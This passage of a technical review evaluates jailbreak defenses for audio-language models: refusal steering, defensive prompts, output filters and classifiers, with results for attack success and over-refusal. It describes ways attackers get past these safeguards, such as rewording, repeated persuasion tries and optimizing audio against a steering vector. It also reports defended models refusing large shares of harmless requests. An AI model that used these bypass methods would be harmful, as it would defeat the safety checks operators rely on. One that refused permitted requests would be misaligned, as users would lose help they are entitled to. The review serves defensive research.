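Refusal steering makes no attempt to find the attack's effects. It adds a fixed vector $v$ to the activations $h$ in each layer while the model writes its answer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The vector $v$ represents refusal, and the number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the defense. Researchers usually compute $v$ by averaging the activations for each of two groups of examples and subtracting one average from the other. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which works on text models, calls the balance between safety and utility a crucial issue for this method.

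In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) applied refusal steering to audio-language models. They first tried two vectors computed from spoken requests. On 250 harmful questions read aloud to Qwen2-Audio, the vectors instead raised attack success from 51.6% to 84.0% and 90.8%, respectively. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the way audio models represent speech. The similarity between activations for harmful and safe requests was 0.67 in text but only 0.06 in audio, on an index where 1 means identical structure.

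The first vector, which was the average for safe requests minus the average for harmful ones, has a simpler explanation. Adding it makes a harmful request resemble a safe one inside the model, and models answer safe requests. This should raise attack success in text as well, but the paper doesn't report that control. The same explanation doesn't apply to the second vector, which pointed from answered harmful requests to refused ones.

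*SARSteer* instead gets its vector from text. Lin and colleagues gave the model spoken harmful requests with and without a written sentence of refusal, and subtracted the average activations without the sentence, $\mu_{\text{harm}}$, from those with it, $\mu_{\text{ref}}$. They then took 100 harmless requests and found the ten directions in which their activations vary most, which form the columns of a matrix $U$. The final vector leaves those directions out:

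$$v_\perp = (I - UU^\top)(\mu_{\text{ref}} - \mu_{\text{harm}}).$$

The vector $v_\perp$ is meant to affect only harmful requests, but it is the same for every request. To a first approximation, it changes the model's refusal score by $\alpha\, w^\top v_\perp$, where $w$ is the gradient of that score. Lin and colleagues assume that for ordinary harmless requests $w$ lies within the directions in $U$, which would make the change zero. But $U$ describes how activations vary between requests, and the score may well be sensitive to other directions. Their supporting test measures how well $v_\perp$ aligns with the activations $h$, whereas the change depends on how well it aligns with $w$. Whether the steering is selective therefore has to be tested experimentally.

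### Over-refusal across six models

Each harmful question in the test has a harmless counterpart. For a question about making a fake bank statement, it's how to obtain an official one. The paper's main measure is the balanced refusal rate, the average of the share of harmful questions refused and the share of harmless ones not refused. (Lin and colleagues abbreviate this as BRR, which Feng and colleagues use for benign refusal rate, where a higher number is worse.)

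A balanced rate can hide over-refusal. Doubling it and subtracting 100 gives the refusal gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful questions minus the rate on harmless ones, in percentage points. The table uses the paper's default of $\alpha = 0.1$ and shows each value without and with steering.

| Model | Attack success rate | Refusal gap (points) | Benign refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6% → 10.8% | 40.4 → 59.9 | 21.6% → – |
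| Kimi-Audio | 15.6% → 10.0% | 22.8 → 77.6 | – |
| MiDashengLM | 12.8% → 0.0% | 14.4 → 6.4 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0% → 31.2% | 43.6 → 60.4 | 0.0% → 0.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2% → 5.2% | 90.6 → 88.0 | 1.0% → 1.6% |
| Voxtral-Mini | 34.0% → 30.0% | 42.8 → 38.4 | 0.4% → 0.8% |

On Qwen2-Audio, steering protected strongly against these static requests, and five runs with different random seeds gave very similar results. The paper doesn't report how often the steered model refused harmless questions, but its refusal rate was 59.9 points higher on harmful questions, so it refused at most 40.1% of the harmless ones. For the undefended model and two prompt defenses, the share of harmful questions refused was at least 100% minus the attack success rate. If the same holds for steering, the steered model refused at least 89% of the harmful questions and therefore at least 29% of the harmless ones,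 up from 21.6%.

MiDashengLM looks worse. Its attack success fell to zero, but its refusal gap also fell nearly to zero. If it refused all the harmful questions, it also refused about 94% of the harmless ones.

On Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral-Mini, steering caused almost no over-refusal but protected much less than on Qwen2-Audio. Voxtral-Mini's improvement was ten questions out of 250, which could be chance. The fixed steering strength, $\alpha$, may be one reason for the weaker protection. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), a text study, tunes $\alpha$ for each model because steering vectors differ in length, and uses the largest value that doesn't make the output degenerate. A higher $\alpha$ might protect Voxtral-Mini better, but nobody has reported how much worse it would make the model for harmless users.

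The scoring adds some uncertainty. The refusal count relies on a phrase list that includes "avoid" and "Hello!", so an answer about avoiding bank fees would count as a refusal. The language model that judges harmfulness tends to overcount harmful answers. When people checked 500 of its labels, they found 43 safe answers labeled harmful and 3 harmful answers labeled safe. *SPIRIT* has the opposite bias.

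Most of the over-refusal would not have shown up on general benchmarks. One of the prompt defenses refused only 2.6% of the AIR-Bench questions but 63.6% of the harmless counterparts. Steering raised Qwen2-Audio's AIR-Bench score slightly, from 7.43 to 7.53, but that does not rule out over-refusal.

Steering models to refuse less has the same problem. *AOR-Bench* (2026) shifted the activations of Qwen2-Audio and two other open audio models to reduce over-refusal, and found that refusals of harmful requests could fall too. Refusals of harmless and harmful requests probably share much of the same activation direction.

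### Steering only when a request looks harmful

Some defenses for text models make the steering depend on the input to avoid this drawback. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several versions. CAST uses the activation pattern to decide whether to steer, AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength, and AlphaSteer learns a transformation constrained to leave activations from harmless inputs nearly unchanged. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) strengthens refusal when the activation already points toward it and strengthens acceptance otherwise.

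Input-dependent steering should lower the benign refusal rate, but it gives an attacker a second way to bypass the defense. A jailbreak that makes the activations for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one would switch the steering off. In the last of these designs, it would even steer the model toward answering.

### Attacks called adaptive

Lin and colleagues include what they call adaptive attacks in an appendix, but they don't say that any of these attacks was optimized with steering switched on.

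| Attack | Model | No defense | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based change to the waveform | Qwen2-Audio | 24.4% | 6.0% |
| Random noise | Qwen2-Audio | 27.2% | 7.2% |
| Reworded requests, read aloud | Kimi-Audio | 58.0% | 10.0% |
| Optimized text suffix, read aloud | Kimi-Audio | 14.0% | 6.0% |

Even on the undefended model, the gradient attack succeeded less often than random noise and much less often than the unaltered questions, which succeeded 51.6% of the time. Lin and colleagues say the changes made the speech harder to understand. That may be true, but a competent attacker would have kept the original recording when the altered one did worse. The suffix attack optimized written text and then converted it to speech, which distorted the result, so it wasn't optimized against either the defended or the undefended audio system.

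An attacker with full access could easily optimize through the steering, since adding a fixed vector doesn't obstruct gradients. The attacker would look for audio that moves the activations back by about $\alpha v_\perp$. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* notes earlier work in which suppressing the refusal direction enabled jailbreaks. That work edited the activations directly, and it is unknown how far audio alone can move them.

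The rewording attack is the most informative of the four because it worked well on the undefended model. Steering cut its success rate to 10% (5 of 50 requests), with a standard error of about 4 points. Searching for rewordings on the steered model would require only queries, and would show whether the rate stays at 10% when an attacker keeps trying.

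## Defensive prompts and output filters

Patching and steering require access to a model's activations. An operator who uses a commercial model through an API usually lacks this access, but can still add text to the prompt or check the answer before the user receives it.

### How added text changes an answer

A language model picks each token according to probabilities that depend on everything already in its context. If the operator adds a defensive prompt $c$ to the input $Z$, the probability of an answer $y$ becomes

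$$P(y \mid c, Z) = \prod_j P(y_j \mid y_{<j}, c, Z).$$

A defensive prompt only has to substantially change the probabilities of the first few response tokens, because a model that has begun to apologize will usually go on to refuse.

Jin and colleagues tested two defensive prompts. Self-Reminder is a written reminder to answer responsibly. In-context defense adds examples of harmful requests being refused, and relies on the model's tendency to continue a pattern. Attackers use the same tendency by supplying examples of compliance. On Lyra-Base, this attack had a success rate of 42.7%, and adding examples of refusal cut it to 0.2%.

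These are Jin and colleagues' results on two models, all for static attacks:

| | None | Self-Reminder | In-context defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2-Audio** | | | |
| Attack success, average of six attacks | 52.5% | 27.6% | 37.6% |
| Attack success, reworded requests | 45.0% | 25.2% | 15.4% |
| Word error rate | 6.85% | 33.12% | 15.83% |
| Answer score (1–10) | 6.25 | 5.64 | 6.16 |
| **Lyra-Base** | | | |
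| Attack success, average of six attacks | 29.0% | 13.9% | 9.1% |
| Attack success, reworded requests | 10.1% | 11.7% | 18.1% |
| Word error rate | 9.03% | 9.23% | 9.18% |
| Answer score (1–10) | 2.81 | 2.91 | 2.82 |

Averaged over the study's four models, both prompts defended better against reworded and persuasive requests than noise, smoothing or downsampling did, which makes sense because the prompts address what a request means. But on Lyra-Base, the example refusals made reworded requests succeed more often. When the attacker optimized appended noise with either prompt in place, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on LLaMA-Omni.

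Self-Reminder nearly quintupled Qwen2-Audio's word error rate but barely changed Lyra-Base's. Jin and colleagues hypothesize that Qwen2-Audio is very sensitive to system prompts (the operator's standing instructions) and refuses to transcribe ordinary speech when the reminder is present. Refusals on about 28% of the audiobook clips would produce this rise, if each refusal counts as about 100% word errors and the other transcripts are unaffected. The model might instead be doing the wrong task, such as replying to the narrator or commenting on the passage. A count of the refusals would settle the question, but the paper doesn't give one.

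### The same prompt on ten models

Feng and colleagues wrote a more careful prompt. It tells the model to refuse practical guidance for harmful acts, but to answer harmless requests normally, including educational, historical and fictional ones about sensitive topics. Across ten open models, it cut average attack success from 0.245 to 0.064, a relative reduction of 73.9%. (The average covers five attacks and the plain harmful requests.)

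Despite the explicit permission, the models' average benign refusal rate rose from 17.1% to 46.1%. The harmless requests in this test touch on sensitive subjects, such as a short story whose main character uses heroin, so everyday users would presumably get fewer refusals. The cost also varied enormously between models:

| Model | Average attack success | Benign refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| MiDashengLM | 32.0% → 10.7% | 5% → 14% |
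| Fun-Audio-Chat | 17.7% → 4.3% | 14% → 26% |
| Voxtral-Mini | 41.5% → 20.2% | 10% → 29% |
| Voxtral-Small | 54.0% → 17.2% | 1% → 51% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 26.0% → 1.0% | 6% → 53% |

The defensive prompt cut the attacks' success by about two thirds on both MiDashengLM and Voxtral-Small. It also raised refusals of benign requests by 9 percentage points on MiDashengLM and 50 on Voxtral-Small. Some attacks succeeded more often with the prompt. On Voxtral-Small, hiding a harmful request among harmless ones worked 39% of the time without the prompt and 50% with it.

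The other defense in the study was VoiceShield, a classifier built on Whisper that checks the incoming clip and can block it before the model runs. VoiceShield cut average attack success to 16.5% and raised the benign refusal rate to 30.7%. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks that state the harmful request openly from 17.6% to 0.4%, but an attacker who tried 20 ways of speaking still succeeded 44.1% of the time, compared with 45.8% with no defense. The prompt added 1.6 percentage points of benign refusals for each point of attack success it removed, and VoiceShield added 1.7. By this crude measure, the prompt is the stronger defense and adds about as many benign refusals per point removed.

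VoiceShield's check takes 0.136 seconds. The prompt requires no separate check, and it appears to make the system faster:

| | Requests refused by all ten models | Requests answered by all ten models |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 2.79 s | 6.35 s |
| VoiceShield | 1.96 s | 6.57 s |
| Defensive prompt | 2.38 s | 4.45 s |

These averages include the time the evaluation's judge took, which a deployed system wouldn't need. They also cover different requests in each row. All ten models answered 23 of the 200 requests without a defense, 14 with VoiceShield and two with the prompt. The 4.45-second average with the prompt is therefore based on two requests, and it reflects how rarely all ten models agreed to answer more than how fast they were.

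### Were the repeated attacks adaptive?

Feng and colleagues ran their repeated-sampling attacks on the defended systems, so the attacks are adaptive, but only weakly. Their dataset contains 2,000 randomly sampled clips for each of the two attacks, 20 for each of the 100 harmful requests. They apparently used the same clips for all ten models and every defense. They did not use failed attempts to choose later clips, or optimize any clip to get past the defensive prompt. The 9.8% success rate of the search over manners of speaking against that prompt is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve with 20 tries.

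The other attacks in the average are static, using a single rewritten version of each request prepared without regard to the defense. The 73.9% reduction therefore mixes evidence from static and non-static attacks. A search that rewrote requests in response to the prompted model's refusals would be a much harder test and would not need access to the weights.

### Checking the finished answer

An output filter leaves the model's input alone. A classifier gives the answer $y$ a harmfulness score $h(y)$, and the system withholds the answer if the score exceeds a threshold $t$. For a single attempt,

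$$\text{attack success} = \Pr(y \text{ is harmful}) \times \Pr\big(h(y) \le t \mid y \text{ is harmful}\big).$$

Lowering the threshold $t$ makes the filter withhold more harmful answers, but also more harmless ones. For example, it may withhold the model's correct answer to a nurse who asks about dangerous drug doses.

A filter that needs the whole answer also delays the response, since a voice assistant can normally start speaking once the first words are ready. If the model takes five seconds to write its answer, the user hears nothing during that time or while the filter runs. Checking the answer in pieces shortens the delay, but the assistant may have already spoken part of a harmful answer by the time the filter recognizes the problem.

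### Prompts and filters side by side

*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three defensive prompts and two output filters on 12 models, including GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The test used 246 harmful requests and eight attacks, four adapted from text and four made for audio. GPT-4o judged the answers. *JALMBench* measured utility with 455 spoken multiple-choice questions on general knowledge.

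The table shows averages over the 12 models. The first three defenses are prompts and the last two are filters.

| Defense | All attacks | Plain requests | Persuasion, 40 tries | AdvWave, rewriting | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 21.5% | 90.4% | 96.2% | 40.3% |
| AdaShield | 34.1% | 9.4% | 57.2% | 75.9% | 34.0% |
| FigStep | 40.5% | 9.2% | 74.6% | 78.6% | 38.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 43.7% | 11.9% | 82.5% | 84.4% | 38.1% |
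| LLaMA-Guard | 35.7% | 0.4% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 40.2% |
| Azure | 43.1% | 12.6% | 84.2% | 80.6% | 40.1% |

("All attacks" includes the plain requests. AdvWave here is a version in which a language model rewrites the request for up to 30 rounds, unlike the optimized noise that Jin and colleagues used. The paper's headings for five other attacks disagree between its tables, so they appear here only in the average.)

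AdaShield, the best defensive prompt, lowered average attack success by 19.6 points and quiz accuracy by 6.3 points. LLaMA-Guard, the best output filter, lowered attack success by 18.0 points and quiz accuracy by 0.1 points. Peng and colleagues conclude that filtering is the better choice for deployment because it gives strong protection with minimal loss of utility.

The quiz can't support that conclusion, because it hardly tests a filter. The models had to give only the correct choice, so a filter mostly received a letter or a few words about general knowledge, with almost nothing to flag by mistake. A fair test would measure how many long, harmless answers about medicines, crime or security the filter withheld. *JALMBench* has no such test and doesn't report the delay that the filters add.

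The accuracy losses from the prompts are more informative, although they vary widely around the average. AdaShield cut accuracy from 44.2% to 25.3% on Qwen2-Audio and from 36.0% to 9.7% on DiVA, another open model. These two models account for 60% of the total loss. DiVA scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it was probably refusing or failing to choose one. On Gemini, AdaShield lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points and cut attack success from 61.7% to 20.7%, compared with 27.2% under LLaMA-Guard.

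The prompts' wording may have contributed to the losses. AdaShield and FigStep came from work on models that process images, and Peng and colleagues adapted their prompts by replacing words such as "image" with "audio". The adapted AdaShield prompt therefore tells the model to examine the audio for "any text or items" that suggest harm, and to apologize if it finds any. A prompt written for speech might cause smaller losses.

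### Why a good filter fails after 40 tries

LLaMA-Guard caught almost every harmful answer to a plain request but did little against persuasion. Repeated attempts explain much of the difference. On plain requests, it missed 0.4 of every 21.5 harmful answers, or about 2%. If an attacker elicited 40 harmful answers and the filter independently missed each one with that probability, at least one would get through 53% of the time.

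The measured rate was 82.1%, even though not all 40 attempts would have produced a harmful answer. The filter must therefore miss more than 2% of the answers to persuasive requests, perhaps because those answers are less explicit. (The judge's mistakes also accumulate over many tries. In a human check of 180 answers, it had labeled three safe ones harmful.)

Peng and colleagues gave the filters only the model's text answer, with a placeholder for the user's question, because some edited clips were too distorted to transcribe accurately. Without the question, a harmful answer can look harmless. Azure's filter was also limited to four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), while the benchmark also contains requests for misinformation and illegal acts.

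Defenses that fail to stop an attack can still make it take more tries. Among requests where an attack eventually worked, LLaMA-Guard increased the average number of tries by 118.6% and AdaShield by 63.8%. Doubling the number of tries matters little unless the operator also limits queries. An attacker can also optimize against the filter and the model together.

### What better filters achieved for text

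Anthropic has published much better results for filters on text. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content, mainly about chemical weapons. One classifier checks the user's input, and another scores the answer token by token so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

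On 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, these classifiers reduced attack success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals on real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The jailbreak prompts were fixed in advance, but Anthropic also invited people to attack the defended system. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts on an early prototype, participants found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on most of the forbidden questions, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable. Anthropic opened the improved version to a public challenge in February 2025. Within a week, four participants had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

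The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. This addresses a weakness of the earlier output classifier, which could miss answers that look harmless in isolation. The paper reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, and Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1%. In 1,700 hours of testing with some 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious vulnerability. (That isn't an attack success rate in the sense used for the audio results, because the attempts were not a fixed set of requests.)

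Most of the saving in computation comes from using two stages. A cheap classifier screens every exchange, partly using activations that the model has already computed, and only suspicious exchanges go to an expensive one. If the cheap stage costs $c_1$, the expensive stage costs $c_2$, and a share $q$ of traffic gets that far, then

$$\text{average cost per exchange} = c_1 + q\,c_2.$$

A false alarm in the low-compute stage uses some of the operator's computation, but the user notices nothing unless the high-compute stage also raises an alarm. The operator can therefore set a cautious threshold in the low-compute stage without refusing many more users.

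The trade-off still exists, as the prototype's refusals show, but better training data and extra computation made it much less severe in the later systems. The narrow subject also helps, because few harmless conversations come near chemical weapons. A filter can therefore be strict about that topic and still refuse only a tiny share of overall traffic, though chemists and toxicologists probably see a higher refusal rate than the average user. *JALMBench* covers seven topics, including hate speech and misinformation, where harmful and harmless answers are harder to separate. Its filters were also general-purpose products not trained for the test. The 0.05% therefore can't be compared with Feng and colleagues' 46.1%, which comes from requests chosen for their sensitive subjects.

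### Would this work for audio?

The output filter should be the easiest part to carry over from text-only models. An audio-language model typically produces text even when it also speaks, and dangerous instructions are the same text whether the user typed or spoke the question. Optimized noise in the input doesn't directly affect a separate filter that receives only the answer, so an attacker would have to use the noise to make the model phrase its answer in a way the filter misses.

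Checking the question is harder. VoiceShield shows that a classifier on the incoming audio can catch openly harmful speech and still miss the same request in a different voice or language. A filter could instead check a transcript from a speech recognizer. Peng and colleagues had difficulty with transcription, but that may not apply to every attack. Whisper's average word error rate was only 1.9% on a sample of the clips that Feng and colleagues edited for pitch, speed and noise, so a filter could have received those questions almost intact. But the recognizer would give attackers another component to fool, and a transcript leaves out tone of voice and background sounds.

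The low-compute stage of Anthropic's system is attractive for audio because its classifier uses the model's own activations and would need no transcript. It might need retraining on spoken requests, though, and Lin and colleagues' failed attempts to derive a refusal vector from speech suggest that this could be difficult. The system's low refusal rate is the least certain to carry over, because speech adds accents, poor microphones and mishearings that don't affect a text filter.

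## Why stronger robustness tends to cost benign performance

Anthropic's later filters refuse very few harmless requests, so robustness evidently doesn't have to reduce benign performance much. In most of the audio results, though, benign performance did drop. Altering more frequency bands raised word error rate under ALMGuard, and so did heavier noise.

Stronger defenses can reduce benign performance in three ways. A defense may remove information that harmless tasks need. Harmless inputs may resemble harmful ones on whatever the defense measures. A defense that is always on also affects every input, even though few inputs are attacks.

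### Missing information and unfamiliar sound

Let $X$ be a recording, $T$ the correct answer to a harmless question about it, and $g_s$ a defense that processes the audio at strength $s$. Then

$$I(T;\, g_s(X)) \le I(T;\, X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Processing can preserve the information about the answer or destroy some of it, but can't add any. If a filter removes the high frequencies that distinguish "sail" from "fail", no model can tell the two words apart from the sound alone.

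Processing can also hurt a model when the audio still contains all the information the model needs, because the processed audio differs from the model's training audio. *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) provides results that help separate this effect from the loss of information. Its filter removes sounds that people can't hear, such as a faint tone next to a loud one. Filtering the input raised the word error rate of Kaldi, an open-source speech recognizer, from 5.90% to 8.74%. A copy of Kaldi trained on filtered speech had an error rate of 6.50%. About four fifths of the increase therefore came from unfamiliar sound, and missing information accounts for at most 0.6 percentage points.

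Discarding audio doesn't always hurt accuracy. When Eisenhofer and colleagues instead kept only the frequencies between 200 and 7,000 Hz and retrained the model, the word error rate fell to 5.55%, though this was the best of many frequency ranges they tried.

An inference-time defense does not change the model's weights, so both effects reduce performance for harmless users. The loss from adding noise to Qwen2-Audio probably has the same two parts, but the published figures don't separate them.

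### A threshold on overlapping scores

Suppose a detector gives each request a suspicion score and refuses anything above a threshold $t$. Scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and scores for attacks follow one with mean $\mu$. Both have a standard deviation of 1. Then

$$\text{benign refusal rate} = \Phi(-t), \qquad \text{share of attacks missed} = \Phi(t-\mu),$$

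where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function.

Static attacks have a mean score of 3, and the operator sets the threshold at 2. The detector refuses 2.3% of harmless requests and misses 15.9% of attacks. An adaptive attacker then finds versions of the same requests that score 1 on average. At the same threshold, the detector now misses 84.1% of attacks. To reduce misses to 15.9% again, the operator has to lower the threshold to 0, and the detector then refuses half of harmless requests.

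| Mean attack score | Attacks missed at threshold 2 | Threshold that misses 15.9% | Benign refusal rate at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.9% | 2 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 1 | 15.9% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 0 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 97.7% | −1 | 84.1% |

Eliminating $t$ from the two formulas gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(1-\text{share missed}) + \Phi^{-1}(1-\text{benign refusal rate}) = \mu.$$

Moving the threshold improves one term only by worsening the other. Improving both requires a larger $\mu$, which means a detector that measures something harder for the attacker to disguise.

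The average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused more often. If nurses' questions about drug doses have a mean score of 1 instead of 0, the detector refuses 15.9% of them at threshold 2 and 84.1% at threshold 0.

Real scores aren't this tidy, and an attack the detector misses may still fail to get a harmful answer from the model, but the shift is realistic. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the detector PIGuard stopped every static attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro but let most adaptive ones through.

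The overlap can be worse than in the last row of the table. Some text defenses refuse prompts with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. Perplexity is high for optimized gibberish but not for a fluent story. *Breaking the Assumptions* predicts that if a semantic attack reads at least as naturally as ordinary prompts, the scores will overlap, or attacks will even score lower than harmless prompts, and the filter will detect almost nothing at any threshold. If attacks score lower, $\mu$ is negative, and the filter refuses a larger share of harmless prompts than of attacks at every threshold.

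### Rare attacks and a defense that is always on

Suppose that one request in 1,000 is an attack. The example then gives these counts per million requests:

| Attack and threshold | Harmless requests refused | Attacks blocked | Harmless refusals per blocked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, threshold 2 | 22,700 | 841 | 27 |
| Adaptive, threshold 2 | 22,700 | 159 | 143 |
| Adaptive, threshold 0 | 499,500 | 841 | 594 |

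Even in the favorable first row, more than 96% of refused requests are harmless. Against the adaptive attacker, lowering the threshold from 2 to 0 blocks 683 more attacks but refuses about 477,000 more harmless requests. The lower threshold is worthwhile only if one harmful answer is at least as bad as about 700 unnecessary refusals.

More generally, let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are attacks, and let one missed attack be as bad as $k$ unnecessary refusals. Minimizing the total harm gives the threshold

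$$t^* = \frac{\mu}{2} + \frac{1}{\mu}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi k}.$$

With $\pi = 0.001$ and $k = 100$, the best threshold is 2.27 against the static attack and 2.80 against the adaptive one. The operator should therefore refuse fewer requests when facing the stronger attacker, because the detector has become too unreliable to justify its false alarms. At 2.80 the detector misses 96% of adaptive attacks, so the operator would need another defense. With $k = 1{,}000$, the best threshold instead falls from 1.5 against the static attack to 0.5 against the adaptive one. An operator can't determine which case applies from the benign refusal rate alone.

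Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that practical systems encounter few adversaries, so designers may be tempted to forgo robustness if it reduces performance on ordinary inputs.

Because attacks are rare, any damage a defense does to harmless inputs is repeated across a very large number of requests. An operator can limit this damage by running the defense only when a detector flags the input. Light noise added 4.6 points to Qwen2-Audio's word error rate on clear speech. If only the 2.3% of harmless clips above the detector's threshold received the noise, the average increase would be about 0.1 points. But as with input-dependent steering, an attacker who keeps the detector's score below the threshold escapes the defense, so the operator avoids the third cause by accepting the second.

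### Theorems for and against an inherent conflict

Researchers have studied whether this conflict is unavoidable in image classifiers. They compare standard accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs a classifier gets right, with robust accuracy, the share it still gets right after the worst permitted change to each input.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct a simple kind of data for which no classifier can do well on both. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

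$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

Each weak feature is only slightly correlated with the label, because $\eta$ is small. Averaging the features predicts the label much better, because the noise in the average shrinks as $d$ grows. With $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$, a classifier that uses only the average is more than 99% accurate. An attacker who can shift every feature by $2\eta$ can change the mean of the weak features from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to below 1%.

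The theorem covers every possible classifier. If its standard accuracy is at least $1-e$, then against an attacker who can change each feature by $2\eta$ or more,

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\, e.$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one that is 96% accurate has at most 76%. A classifier that relies only on the strong feature gets 95% on both measures.

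The attack shifts the weak features of a positive example so that it looks exactly like a negative example whose strong feature happens to be wrong. A classifier that answers "positive" is right about the attacked example but wrong about the negative one. Such negatives make up only $1-p$ of negative examples, so answering "negative" instead gains a little standard accuracy, but the classifier then fails on the attacked examples, which are far more common under attack.

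Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs it gets right without an attack but that a permitted change can push across the decision boundary. This decomposition follows from the definitions and holds for any classifier. The two terms conflict only when reducing one increases the other.

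Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and labels alternate in strips as wide as the permitted change. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every input lies within reach of a boundary. A classifier that always answers "positive" has no boundary to cross, so its natural and robust errors are both 50%. Their training method, TRADES, penalizes answers that change under attack, and an adjustable weight sets how much that penalty counts relative to accuracy.

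Yang and colleagues reply that real image data isn't like either example. They call data $r$-separated if inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. For such data, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest member is perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than $r$. The classifier is robust because an altered input is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other.

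In four image datasets, excluding a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures, the closest pair of images from different classes was at least three times as far apart as the change attackers are usually allowed. In the construction by Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the classes overlap, and the attacker can move the weak features from one class's mean to the other's.

I think Yang and colleagues are right that the theorem doesn't show a conflict for small changes to ordinary images. Their own proof gives little help in building a model, though, because the classifier in it needs the distance to every possible member of a class, not just to the examples in a dataset. The networks they trained still mostly showed the trade-off:

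| Training | Standard accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy, MNIST | Robust accuracy, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 86.0% |
| TRADES, strongest setting tested | 84.5% | 48.6% | 99.6% | 98.7% |

Robust training lowered standard accuracy by 9 points on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, but did not lower it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, slightly improved both standard and robust accuracy for TRADES on CIFAR-10, to 84.7% and 52.3%. Yang and colleagues take results like this as evidence that the trade-off comes from current training methods.

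### What changes for a defended chatbot

These theorems compare error on a set of inputs with error on attacked versions of the same inputs. In Zhang and colleagues' setting, robust error can never be lower than natural error. A jailbreak test attacks harmful requests but measures utility on harmless ones, so their equation doesn't connect the two axes of the trade-off curve. A chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero and no utility, so that end of the curve is always achievable.

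The same bookkeeping still works within the harmful requests. Attack success is the share that get a harmful answer when spoken plainly, plus the share that the model handles safely until the attacker changes something. With the figures from Feng and colleagues for 20 manners of speaking:

| Defense | Harmful answer to plain speech | Added by the search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 38.7% | 45.8% |
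| VoiceShield | 4.4% | 39.7% | 44.1% |
| Defensive prompt | 0.3% | 9.5% | 9.8% |

VoiceShield slightly reduced harmful answers to plain speech but did nothing about requests within reach of a different delivery. The defensive prompt reduced both.

A second difference is that the defender can't choose the model. Yang and colleagues prove that a good classifier exists among all possible functions, but an inference-time defense can produce only the functions that come from adding something around a model's fixed weights, and a good one may not be among them. The negative theorem carries over more easily, because a classifier with a defense attached is still a classifier. The limit therefore applies to it whenever the data have the assumed form, though it is unknown whether a chatbot's inputs have anything like that form.

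A chatbot's utility can also decline without any answer becoming wrong in the classifier's sense, for instance if a defense makes its answers vaguer.

How much an attacker can change the audio matters most. Recordings of different requests usually differ by far more than a faint perturbation can change them, so Yang and colleagues' optimism may well apply to attacks that must stay inaudible. It does not extend to a user who can reword the request or record a new one. That user can send any audio, including a story that someone else might tell innocently, so no distance between harmful and harmless recordings is large enough to help.

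### Adversarial training of speech models

Developers who can retrain the model can also use adversarial training, in which they repeatedly attack the model during training and teach it to respond correctly to the attacked inputs. The audio then reaches the model intact, and the model adapts to the changes made by training, so neither part of the first cause has to apply.

Alexos, Peri and colleagues believe their 2025 Interspeech paper, *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, is the first to use adversarial training against jailbreaks of speech models. They joined a speech encoder to one of two language models, FLAN-T5-large (800 million parameters) or FLAN-T5-XL (3 billion). After ordinary training on spoken questions, they alternated between two kinds of pass through the data. In one, a gradient-based attack altered each of 6,600 harmful questions (4 hours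 of synthetic speech) to elicit compliance, and the model learned to refuse the altered version. In the other, the model learned to answer up to 150 hours of harmless questions.

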